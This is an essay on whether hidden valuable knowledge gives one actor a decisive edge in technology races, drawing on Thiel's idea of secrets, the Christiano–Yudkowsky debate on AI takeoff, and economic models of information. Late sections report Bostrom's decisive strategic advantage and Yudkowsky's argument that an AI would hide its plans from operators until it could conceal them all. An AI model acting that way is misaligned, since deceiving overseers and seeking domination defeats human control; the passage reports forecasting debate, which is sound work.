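# Whether hidden valuable knowledge gives a single actor a decisive edge in technology races

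## What counts as a valuable secret, and what would make its holder's edge decisive?

In the summer of 1999, the team behind PayPal, an online payments company, gave up on beaming money between handheld computers and turned to sending it by e-mail. According to Blake Masters's notes on a 2012 Stanford class taught by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, the team believed it had found a very big secret. It also believed the idea was easy enough that others would soon have it, so it told only the people it needed to and moved as fast as it could.

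PayPal was in a technology race, a contest in which several people, firms or states try to be the first to make the same discovery or build the same technology. Competitors differ in money, staff and skill, and they may also differ in what they know. A small competitor that knows something valuable may beat richer ones that do not know it or do not take it seriously. The question is how often this happens, and how often it produces a decisive edge, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough that rivals can no longer change the outcome. Economists and historians of science have worked on parts of this question for decades, and in 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about it.

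### What a secret is

Rob Bensinger, a participant in that dispute, gave a workable definition of a secret in the discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript. He described it as important information that one can use to get an edge in something, and that either nobody has discovered yet or few people know. He wrote this after Christiano said he did not know exactly what the term meant.

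The definition excludes most gossip, which may be scarce but is rarely important. It also excludes knowledge that everyone has. As Fisher (2019) points out in *Summary of 'Zero to One', Chapter 8*, the Pythagorean theorem is important and once belonged to a small circle of initiates, but it gives nobody an edge now that everyone knows it. The phrase "few people know" needs some care, because a fact reported in every newspaper can still give an edge if nearly everyone who reads it ignores it. In a race, a secret is therefore best understood as valuable knowledge that few or no rivals act on.

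Bensinger took the term from Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014), which grew out of the Stanford class, and he referred the others to *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness*, a post of long extracts from the book. Thiel sorts truths by how hard they are to obtain. Conventions are easy truths that nearly everyone accepts, secrets are hard to find but within reach, and mysteries are things that nobody can find out. Superstring theory is a possible mystery, according to the class notes, since physicists cannot readily design experiments to test it. A truth can change category. The Pythagorean theorem went from secret to convention, and a convention can become a secret again when people stop believing it. It is also hard to tell a secret from a mystery beforehand. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem after mathematicians had failed to for some 350 years, which had looked like good evidence that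 nobody ever would.

Thiel also divides secrets by subject. Secrets about nature concern the physical world, and people find them by experiment or calculation. Secrets about people concern what people hide, or what they want without admitting it. He thinks most people looking for secrets neglect the second kind. One of his examples is Tesla. By his account, a wish to be fashionable drove much of the investment in clean technology, though no investor could comfortably admit it, and Tesla did well by recognizing this and selling an expensive, stylish electric car.

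On this basis, Thiel claims in the book that every great business has at its centre a secret hidden from outsiders (quoted in High Tech in the Hub's *founding secrets*, 2015). Danco (2015), in *Secrets*, takes his reasoning to be that if every firm knows the same things, every firm can offer the same product, and competition drives profits towards zero. Thiel adds that many secrets remain, and that people overlook them because schools reward small steps, being alone and wrong is frightening, comfortable people have no need to search, and a world full of clever people seems to leave nothing for any one person to find.

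The evidence for the claim is thin. Thiel's cases are mostly successes chosen after the fact, and he doesn't count the founders who held equally unpopular convictions and went bankrupt. Masters's notes include the caveat that any supposed secret has a good chance of being false. Even if every great company began with a secret, it would not follow that secrets usually produce great companies, and how often they do is what matters for judging a race. A reader who commented on the post of extracts objected that Thiel puts geographical discovery, scientific progress and social justice under one word without explaining what connects them. That objection seems fair, but it matters less here because a technology race involves only knowledge of how to build something or of what people will do with it once it exists.

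### Undiscovered, concealed and overlooked knowledge

Knowledge can be missing from a rival's plans for three different reasons.

Valuable knowledge may be hidden because nobody has discovered it yet. For example, nobody had a proof of Fermat's last theorem before Wiles, who started work in 1986 and had a complete proof by 1995. Undiscovered knowledge gives nobody an edge, but it matters because someone searching may find it.

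Valuable knowledge may be concealed, meaning that its holder deliberately keeps it from rivals. When PayPal began to lose money to fraud, it learned that banks had the same problem. According to Masters's notes, banks did not like to admit that thieves took hundreds of millions of dollars from them every year, so they set aside reserves for the losses and kept quiet. A newcomer to payments could not easily learn how large the problem was.

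A valuable secret may also be something that anyone can see but few people value. Thiel calls these "open but unsuspected secrets", and his example, which Danco quotes, is the lodging company Airbnb. Anyone could see that homes had empty rooms and that travellers paid high prices for hotels, but very few people thought that strangers would rent those rooms to avoid hotel prices.

Holders can lose their monopoly on the three kinds of knowledge in different ways. A rival who searches in the same place can make the same discovery without stealing anything. Concealed knowledge can be rediscovered in this way too, and it can also leak. Using overlooked knowledge reveals it to others. Once Airbnb had customers, every rival could see that the idea worked. Knowledge can also move from one kind to another. Wiles told almost nobody what he was doing for about seven years, so each partial result went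 from undiscovered to concealed as he reached it.

### The race, the prize and the lead

The searchers in a race are the people, firms or states trying to find the knowledge or build the technology. The prize is what the winner gains, whether money, power or credit. The lead is the time between the first searcher's success and the second's. If one firm has a working product in March and the next in September, the lead is six months. A searcher is the sole holder of a secret while no other searcher has it.

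A secret may lengthen an existing lead or give one to a searcher that would otherwise have come last. Either way, the lead's value can depend on the market. A six-month lead can be worth a great deal where customers stay with the first product they adopt, and very little where they switch every year. Masters's notes similarly contrast big secrets with the small ones on which most Silicon Valley companies are built, which rivals copy very quickly. The bigger the secret, and the more likely a company is to be the only one that has it, the more time the company has to act.

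### Three strengths of edge

People who say that a secret "won the race" may have in mind any of three quite different outcomes.

The weakest form of decisive edge is finishing first. In some races, a lead of a few weeks can secure nearly the whole prize. Mathematicians, for example, credit a theorem to whoever proves it first, and a second proof a month later earns far less. In most commercial races, finishing first secures much less, because rivals can still enter, improve on the product and take the customers.

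A stronger outcome is a lasting monopoly, in which the winner remains the only serious supplier long after rivals know what it did. This is the outcome Thiel has in mind. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, that a founder should want the company to be a monopoly always. In the extracts Wang collected in *Lecture notes by Peter Thiel*, he advises founders to find or create a new market, monopolise it, and then expand the monopoly over time. His favourite example is Google, which he said in a talk reported by Stanford Law School had had basically no competition in search since 2002. Google was not the first search engine, so a firm doesn't have to finish first to hold a monopoly, and finishing first doesn't guarantee one either.

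The third and strongest is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom coined the term for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, but the definition fits a state or any other actor. Even a monopolist as secure as Google falls far short, since courts and governments can still overrule it. The advantage required also depends on the circumstances, and according to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because a dominant actor may also have to be safe from every present and future attack.

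An actor with such an advantage may not use it. People hesitate to risk everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. The atomic bomb shows how much the three strengths of advantage can differ. The United States had the bomb first, in 1945, and was the only country with it until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The Americans did not try to dominate the world in those four years, so whether they could have is guesswork.

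### Five conditions for a decisive secret

For a secret to decide a race, five things have to go right for its holder.

1. One actor finds it alone. With overlooked knowledge, where the bare facts are public, this means that only one actor has the insight. PayPal expected to fail this condition within a short time and planned accordingly.
2. The actor sees its value. Millions of people knew that they had a spare room. A searcher can also err in the other direction and stake years on an insight that turns out to be worthless.
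3. The actor can use it. Knowing that a bomb is possible does not supply the uranium. Bensinger observed that the physics of nuclear weapons happened to require rare materials, many scientists and a large engineering project, which ruled out anyone working alone; had the physics been kinder, one person with an unfashionable idea might have been enough.
4. The actor keeps it long enough. Rivals must neither learn it nor find it for themselves before the holder has put it to use.
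5. The actor turns the lead into a lasting win. The holder needs something that survives the end of the secret, such as a customer base that rivals cannot win back, or, at the extreme, the power to stop them from competing.

How hard the fifth condition is to meet depends on how strong the edge has to be. If the first to finish takes the whole prize, the condition is met as soon as the holder finishes first. For a decisive strategic advantage, it may be the hardest of the five to meet.

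The conditions can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a chance of 0.7, given that the ones before it have been met. The chance that all five hold is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. For the whole to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 0.87.

Multiplying the chances is correct if 0.7 is the chance of each step "given that the ones before it have been met". If 0.7 is instead the chance of each step taken by itself, multiplying is correct only when the steps are independent, and they may not be. Suppose half of all secrets are deep, with a 0.9 chance at every step, and half are shallow, with a 0.5 chance. The average at each step is still 0.7, but the chance that all five hold is about 0.31, nearly double the earlier figure, because the depth that lets one actor find a secret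 alone also helps it keep the secret.

Other links work in the opposite direction, most plainly the one between using a secret and keeping it. According to Masters's notes, a holder who tells nobody keeps the secret safe but finds no one to work with him, while one who tells everybody can raise a team but will probably create competitors too. Thiel's answer is to tell only those who need to know, and Fisher summarises Thiel's idea of a company as a group of people built around a secret. Even limited disclosure is risky. In June 1999 PayPal turned down a candidate for a management post, and a few weeks later he tried to launch a rival.

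A list of conditions can also make an event look less likely than it is, because splitting the event into more steps without raising the probability of each one shrinks their product. Bensinger considered a person in 1800 who somehow learns that new physics will one day allow bombs that destroy cities, and who wonders whether a lone scientist might build the first. That scientist would have to know something that few others know and be able to act on it without great resources. Bensinger agreed that these extra requirements should lower the probability, but perhaps not dramatically, because most of what made the scenario strange was that such bombs could exist at all.

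The number of races also matters. A holder with a 0.17 chance of winning decisively will probably not do so, but across ten independent races with one such holder each, the chance that at least one holder wins decisively is about 0.84.

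## Why do forecasters disagree about how common such secrets are?

The 0.7 in that calculation is invented, and forecasters who have thought hard about technology would replace it with very different numbers. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, spent several days in September 2021 arguing in a private chat about Christiano's 2018 essay on how quickly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected the change to come through many improvements, spread over years and visible to everyone in the industry. Yudkowsky thought one project might, with little warning, build something far more powerful than its rivals had.

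Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's essay described a world with no secrets in Thiel's sense. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the route to powerful AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it, because every capable investor would know the route and know that it was profitable. Yudkowsky did not believe the real world was like this. Christiano later replied that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work.

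### Christiano's case

Christiano has two reasons for expecting few decisive secrets, and he thinks that either has force without the other.

He called it a strong empirical fact about technology that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work. A single idea supplies only a small part of what a useful product needs. The more people have already searched an area, the more confident he is that doing much better will take a great deal more work. He sees this as an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

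The other, which he held a little less firmly, is that bigger returns attract more people. For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is worth almost as much, somebody will build it first. His essay gives the example of a firm that can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. On this reasoning, the most powerful system will have close competitors when it appears.

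Christiano does expect jumps in areas where few people work, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. He also expects individual projects to jump all the time when they pick up a trick that the leaders already use, but the leaders have few easy tricks left. Areas are usually neglected because success in them isn't worth much, so the jumps tend to stop at levels that hardly matter. More people work on a technology as it becomes more important, so jumps become rarer. As a rough yardstick, he would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, though a tenfold return in a case chosen for its success would not surprise him.

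The argument depends on spending growing gradually. Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. One actor could then make a lot of progress on an approach before anyone else had started on it.

### Hanson's lumps

The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about much the same thing in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought that a technology improves mainly through many small advances, which different people make in different places and which soon spread. He thought that rare large advances contribute only a little.

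The size of individual improvements limits how much one actor can gain from knowing something its rivals don't. Suppose a product's quality is the sum of 1,000 equal improvements. If one firm has them all and its rivals lack ten, its product is about 1 per cent better than theirs. But if a single improvement supplies half the quality and the rivals lack only that one, the firm's product is twice as good.

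Hanson later looked for evidence in citations. In every academic field, a few papers collect far more citations than the rest, and the spread looks much the same from field to field once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI research depends on unusually large lumps of progress. The inference is reasonable, but the lumps could still be large in every field. Citations also measure how much other researchers use published work. A method that a firm conceals gets none, and an overlooked paper gets few until people see its value, so the data are weakest for the kind of idea that could decide a race.

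Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly took Christiano's side in 2021, made a related claim. He argued that the ideas people have explored so far are spread out enough that the law of large numbers holds as a first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute. But he thought Hanson overestimated how evenly matched rivals are. Based on data on innovation and market shares, Shulman expected the leading technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, and one firm to often dominate its market.

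### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky agreed that important things often take a lot of work, but replied that Christiano's conclusion needs further premises: that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. He thought that 20 or 200 people can sometimes do the job, that teams of core researchers often work less well as they grow beyond about fifty people, and that an invention need not have a predecessor that could do much of the same thing.

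His main argument is that a small missing piece can separate failure from a large effect, and his favourite illustration is the nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings that each one causes. Start with a million splittings and follow the reaction for 10,000 generations. With a factor of 0.999 about 45 remain:

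1,000,000 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 45.

With a factor of 1.001, there are about 22 billion. The two reactors' factors differ by only a fifth of a per cent, but this one's output is nearly 500 million times the other's. Yudkowsky remarked that physicists had an almost critical reactor only about an hour before they had a critical one.

A precursor with most of the ideas therefore need not have a proportionate share of the impact. Yudkowsky asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. Chimpanzees, by his account, have nearly all of the biology behind the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He said he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which a technology with 95 per cent of the ingredients had even 10 per cent of the impact. Such cases do exist in the industries Christiano had in mind, where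 last year's chip does most of what this year's does. Yudkowsky accepted that some highly competitive industries work that way, but denied that they are the normal setting for big moments in technology.

Yudkowsky also thinks that institutions are bad at finding valuable opportunities. He wrote that if capable organisations acted on everything of value, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid-19, because somebody would have worked out how much a fast vaccine would earn. This is a fair example of overlooked value, though laws and price controls were partly responsible. His example from finance is weaker. Share prices had just fallen over the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, which he had read about several weeks earlier. He asked why investors in AI should react early if so many traders could react so late. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen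 only 1.5 per cent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 per cent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky conceded that a 2 per cent move is close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings in prices more closely tied to Evergrande. Even those swings do not show that traders had missed anything, since prices also jump when the news is new.

Yudkowsky also said that Steve Jobs had searched for a successor with most of his gift for design and failed to find one, although Apple could have paid almost anything. If nobody among eight billion people comes close to Jobs, the leading AI project may have no close rival among the handful that exist. The evidence for the story about Jobs is slight. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky cited his memory of a conversation with an acquaintance. Shulman thought ordinary statistics would explain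 such a gap, because people near the top on several traits at once are extremely rare. If a job needs four independent talents, each found in one person in a hundred, about 80 people in the world have all four. A leading laboratory could owe its position to a similarly rare combination. Yudkowsky believed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had won at predicting the shapes of proteins because it alone knew how to put so many known pieces together.

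Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a practical objection to the view that such secrets are common. Every ambitious start-up can tell a plausible story about an overlooked fact that will overturn its industry, and most are wrong. Thiel had invested in many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving its vision, even when the investment made money. He named no companies, and SpaceX, in which Thiel's fund invested in 2008, is arguably an exception. Still, anyone who gives each such story more than a 5 per cent chance needs some way to avoid believing far too many of them.

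### How each side reads the same cases

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in more detail than any other case. It shocked Yudkowsky, who recalled nobody in the field announcing a year ahead that programs were about to overtake the best professionals. Christiano thought AlphaGo was roughly on trend after accounting for the extra computing power. He was more impressed by AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself by playing against itself.

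He first put AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught system, about five years ahead of trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in roughly five, or eleven years ahead of trend. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and self-play tends to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. He settled on about ten years and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

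Ten years is a huge lead, which Christiano explained by saying that hardly anyone had invested in building better Go programs. Single programmers had written many of the earlier programs, while DeepMind used a large team and a lot of computing power. This explanation fits his theory well, but it also means that AlphaZero is weak evidence for either side about races in which many rich competitors already take part.

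The dispute over the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane is about what counts as a large effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that earlier machines did not fly and this one did. Christiano granted that the brothers knew "a bit of stuff", but argued that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that it became an industry as it improved. Bensinger attributed to him the view that others could see there was something to find but left it alone because it would not make them rich. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who took part in the discussion, explained the difference in terms of measurement. The first flight may look like a leap on a measure such as height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but it did not change the cost of carrying a passenger a mile, which large industries were competing to reduce.

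Bitcoin is harder for Christiano to explain. Yudkowsky observed that no earlier cryptocurrency had used 95 per cent of the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. His explanation was that governments had already shut down e-gold, an earlier digital currency. A version 10 per cent better would have been just as illegal, so only a design that the authorities could not easily stop had any chance. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. That may be right if one counts useful output, but holders of bitcoin had by then gained hundreds of billions of dollars. Few people had looked for such gains because few believed they existed. This counts against the rule that bigger returns attract more people, at least when nobody can see the returns beforehand.

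Christiano placed the atomic bomb closer to Yudkowsky's end of the range than almost anything else in history. But he noted that the project took years and cost tens of billions in today's dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. He added that it would have taken another few years and a similar sum for the bomb to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that a suitable graph can make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, and that this casts doubt on the method of choosing graphs.

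### Can investment settle what is possible?

Bensinger objected to using such historical cases at all. There may be an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person can, on modest computers. Whether it exists doesn't depend on how much investors have spent on AI, and the history of bridges and steamships would look the same either way. He argued that someone estimating how powerful the first nuclear weapon would be should study physics and pay little attention to the first telescope.

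Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the historical method by arguing that if discoveries in many fields have rarely had an immediate impact, there may be a common reason, even if nobody has identified it. He compared the problem to estimating whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton in her house. Someone who knows nothing about her should say that she probably doesn't, because most people don't, but should raise the estimate sharply on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah's starting estimate for a sudden, very large impact from AI was about 5 per cent, and he had seen nothing about AI that justified a similarly sharp change. Bensinger thought that the example of human intelligence, which has already transformed the planet once, was exactly that kind of evidence.

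Bensinger is right that investment cannot create or abolish an algorithm. Past investment is still evidence about whether an easy one remains to be found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a field contains a cheap route to some great prize, and that if it does, a team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a year. Twenty team-years then pass without success. The chance that the route exists falls to

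0.9^20 ÷ (0.9^20 + 1) ≈ 0.11.

If the teams are all looking in the wrong place, so that each has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the secret in a year, the same twenty team-years lower the probability that an easy secret exists only to 0.45. A crowded field is therefore good evidence against an easy secret only if its searchers look in many places rather than copy one another. This gives Christiano a reply to Bensinger, but it depends on how well people search, which Yudkowsky disputes.

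The historical record is also less smooth than Shah's 5 per cent might suggest. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, looked at the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had plausibly included a big jump. His judgements were quick, and critics challenged his entries for printing and the transistor. In the transistor's case, they pointed out that computing power per dollar grew at about the same pace before and after the invention. AI Impacts, a research group, examined 38 trends and found 10 events that produced large, well-supported jumps, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them, so its figures don't show how common such jumps are.

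Shah accepted 24 per cent as a reasonable chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, but the chance of a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI, must be lower. A jump also need not involve a secret, since several rivals may see it coming and make it at about the same time, as governments on both sides did with radar before and during the Second World War.

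### Where does a field begin and end?

Christiano's prediction is about crowded fields, so it depends on what one counts as a field. AlphaGo was a great leap by a small team, which is what Christiano would expect if the field is computer Go, which was nearly empty, but not if it is software, one of the most crowded fields, where firms were already spending billions. Yudkowsky made the same point about the first aeroplane, which could be counted as part of all work on travelling machines, and about the first reactor and bomb, which could be counted as part of all military research. In each case the broader field had plenty of money, but too little went to the specific problem to guarantee that two groups would try the same thing. By the same reasoning, the world could put a trillion dollars into AI and the decisive system could still come from an unusual project outside the mainstream.

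This objection is strong against any boundary that someone draws after seeing the outcome. Yudkowsky compared such reasoning to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "heady" occasions, when looking at the coin is part of identifying a heady occasion.

It helps to count work according to how likely it was to produce the same idea. Engineers who wrote accounting software were not going to discover a better Go program, so their salaries don't belong in the count. Research on image recognition partly does, because AlphaGo used the same kind of neural network. Christiano made a similar argument about AI. He thought a route to powerful AI was unlikely to stay hidden, because it would have to help machines solve problems in general without helping with anything people already used machine learning for, and he considered it "all the same stuff". But nobody can be sure which existing work would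 lead to an idea that is still undiscovered, so this way of counting reduces the problem without removing it.

Predictions made in advance would test both men's views more fairly than old cases do. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, including scores on AI tests, the size of industries, wages, and the commercial value of programs that write code. He also predicted that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew. Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet. He expected something to rise sharply above its trend, but he could not say what, and he would usually guess that any particular trend would continue over the next few years. His position is consistent but hard to test. Christiano complained, with some justification, that someone who makes the same short-term forecasts as his opponent cannot also claim a better record.

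### Where they part

Much of the dispute comes down to three points, and a person can side with Christiano on one and with Yudkowsky on another.

Forecasters disagree because they have different views on how much more valuable some ideas are than others. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized the difference as it applies to AI. In his account, Christiano thinks people already have nearly all of the basic insights and that what remains is painstaking work at larger scale, while Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing and that AI will advance quickly once somebody finds them.

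Forecasters disagree because they have different views of how well rivals search for such knowledge. Christiano thinks a visible prize attracts enough capable people to explore the promising approaches. Yudkowsky thinks many people pursue the wrong approaches and large organisations ignore knowledge they could obtain. He mentioned that even in chipmaking, where competitors invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage no competitor shared, as Intel had before it. Christiano answered that the reward for overtaking TSMC was tiny compared with the sums he expected people to invest in AI.

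They also disagree about how directly a technical lead becomes power. Christiano expects a system that could improve itself beyond human control in a month to come years before one that could do it in a day. The slower system would therefore take over first, and whoever led at any moment would face rivals with something nearly as good. Yudkowsky thinks a small final improvement can change what it is sensible for an AI to do. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would wait, because they would catch it, but it could act once it could hide them all. He also thinks regulation widens the gap between modest and powerful systems, because it keeps modest systems from changing the economy but does not restrain a system strong enough to ignore it. If he is right, a lead of a few months, which Shulman regards as quite ordinary, could decide the outcome.

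## How can a searcher tell that knowledge is both valuable and unknown to rivals?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how common secrets are, but a searcher has to judge one idea at a time. Suppose an engineer thinks of a cheaper way to build a battery and finds that nobody sells one made that way. Everyone may have missed the idea, a rival may be working on it in private, or several firms may have tried it and failed, since firms seldom publish their failures. In *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness*, Thiel describes the doubt that somebody cleverer would already have found anything good. That doubt is often justified, so the engineer needs a way to tell when it is not.

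### Why some valuable knowledge must remain

Economists have studied a version of this problem in financial markets. If share prices already reflected all available information, as a well-known theory holds, nobody could profit by studying a company. Nobody would then pay to study one, and the information would never reach the price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modeled this puzzle in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

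Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is news that any trader can learn by paying a fee, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who pay the fee buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price, so the others can learn something from the price for nothing. They cannot learn everything, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that the asset is scarce. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the fee becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when paying and not paying leave a trader equally well off. If some traders pay and others don't, then at that point

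V(uninformed) ÷ V(informed) = e^(2ac),

where V is the variance of the return given what a trader knows, c is the fee, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, uninformed traders face about 22 per cent more variance than informed ones. If the fee doubles, they face about 49 per cent more. As the fee approaches zero, the gap disappears and the price reveals almost everything the informed traders know.

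More random variation in supply makes the price harder to read, but this leads more traders to pay the fee, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the gap does not widen. Without any random variation, and with a low enough fee, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone pays, the price reveals the information and each payer would do better to stop, but if nobody pays, a trader can gain by starting.

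So some valuable knowledge must be unused, at least where finding it takes money or effort. But the engineer may not gain by looking for it. All the traders in the model are alike, and those who buy the news end up no better off than those who don't, because the fee uses up their gains. Unused knowledge is worth seeking only for somebody who can get it more easily than rivals can. PayPal, for example, learned about fraud against banks because thieves were robbing PayPal too. In the stock market, share prices reveal some of what informed people know to everyone else. Technology has nothing quite like a share price, so valuable knowledge may go unused for longer there.

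### Asking why nobody has done it

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky suggests that a searcher can judge whether others are likely to have missed an idea by asking who could have found it, who would have been paid for it, and what stopped them. If thousands of competent people would have grown rich from the idea and nothing stood in their way, it probably doesn't work. Their failure to use it is only weak evidence that it doesn't work if the people able to find it had no reason to look.

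The estimated chance that an idea works can depend heavily on how many rivals had reason to look for it. Suppose the battery idea starts with an even chance of working and that, if it works, each of ten firms had an independent 30 per cent chance of having it on sale by now. None has, so the chance that it works falls to about 3 per cent. If nine of the firms had no reason to look, only the tenth firm's inaction is evidence against the idea, and the chance is about 41 per cent.

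Yudkowsky sorts the obstacles into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide are not the people who would benefit, as when a hospital's purchasing office chooses equipment it will never use. Sometimes the people who know something cannot prove it to those who don't. For example, an investor who cannot tell a good inventor from a plausible fraud may turn both away. Yudkowsky gives most weight to bad equilibria, in which everyone might gain by changing together but nobody gains by changing alone. Researchers may all dislike the journals' taste in papers, for example, but one who ignores it will struggle to find a job.

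In his own example, his wife's winter depression had not responded to the usual treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He found no studies of much stronger light, but he did not conclude that it was useless, because he thought medical researchers had little to gain from trying odd treatments. He hung more than a hundred LED bulbs around their flat, and her symptoms mostly went away. One patient with no comparison group is poor evidence about the treatment, but the case does show how cheap it can be to check an idea. He also tried to save money by ordering the cheapest bulbs from Hong Kong, on the theory that American shops were overcharging, but those bulbs were dim and badly coloured.

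Yudkowsky did not expect to make a fortune from the bulbs, because whatever had kept researchers from testing them would probably keep doctors from adopting them. A searcher in a race therefore has to find an obstacle that stopped rivals but will not stop the searcher.

Spotting a rival's mistake is also easier than profiting from it. Many onlookers correctly predicted that Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up that raised $41 million, would fail. They could not make money from the prediction because the company was private and there was no way to bet against its shares. In such a market, sceptics cannot easily push down the price of something overvalued, but anyone with money can buy something undervalued. The engineer should therefore find it easier to believe that rivals are wasting money on a bad battery than that they are ignoring a good one.

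The test's weakness is that almost anyone can pass it. Every industry has some foolish rule or badly rewarded group, and a searcher who is fond of an idea will find one. Yudkowsky warns about this in *Living in an inadequate world*, where he imagines people who notice one flaw in a system and conclude they can exploit it. Nobody has measured how often people who use his test are right.

### How much a test can prove

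If few of the ideas tested are right, even a good test leaves more doubt than most people expect. Suppose that 1 in 100 contrarian ideas is right, and a test passes 90 per cent of the right ideas and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The test passes 9 of the right ideas and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 ideas that pass, or about 8 per cent, are right.

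A second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, helps much more:

| Tests passed | Right ideas left | Wrong ideas left | Chance that an idea is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

A right idea is nine times as likely to pass each test as a wrong one, so each pass multiplies the odds that the idea is right by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the first pass raises them to 1 to 11, and the idea is still very probably wrong.

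A second opinion is much more useful when it is independent of the first. If the engineer asks two chemists who trained in the same laboratory, they may share blind spots. Suppose the second chemist approves half of the wrong ideas that the first approved, instead of a tenth. An idea they both approve is then right only about 14 per cent of the time. A working prototype would be a better second test, because whether a battery works does not depend on the chemists' prejudices. It may also be safer, since every expert the engineer consults is one more person who knows the idea.

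### Valuable knowledge in public view

Valuable knowledge can go unused even when it is public. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up, often had thick blood and sticky platelets. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help such patients. He could find nobody who had already published the full argument.

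A clinical trial soon partly supported him. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), doctors gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which, and then cooled their hands. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack had risen from about 31 minutes to 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer set off an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. The trial was small, and the two groups differed by only a few people. The doctors said they ran it because of fish oil's known effect on blood vessels, so they may have reached the idea independently of Swanson.

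Yudkowsky's questions give a plausible explanation for the gap. A specialist in circulation had little reason to read about fish, and a drug company could not easily patent an oil that chemists already sold. The finder therefore had little to gain except credit, which makes the case a poor example of a secret that could win a race.

Computers can now search for such links on a much larger scale. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts to learn which words appear in similar contexts. They then looked for materials whose names were used like those of known thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, although no abstract had made the connection. To test the method, they trained it only on papers published before a given year and checked which materials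 researchers studied later. On average, researchers were about eight times as likely to study one of its top 50 suggestions as a thermoelectric within five years as they were to study a random material. But when the team compared the suggestions only with materials that had a basic electronic property that thermoelectrics need, the ratio fell to about three. A chemist could therefore have matched much of the program's apparent foresight by filtering for that property. The test also measured only whether researchers studied a material, not whether it worked well.

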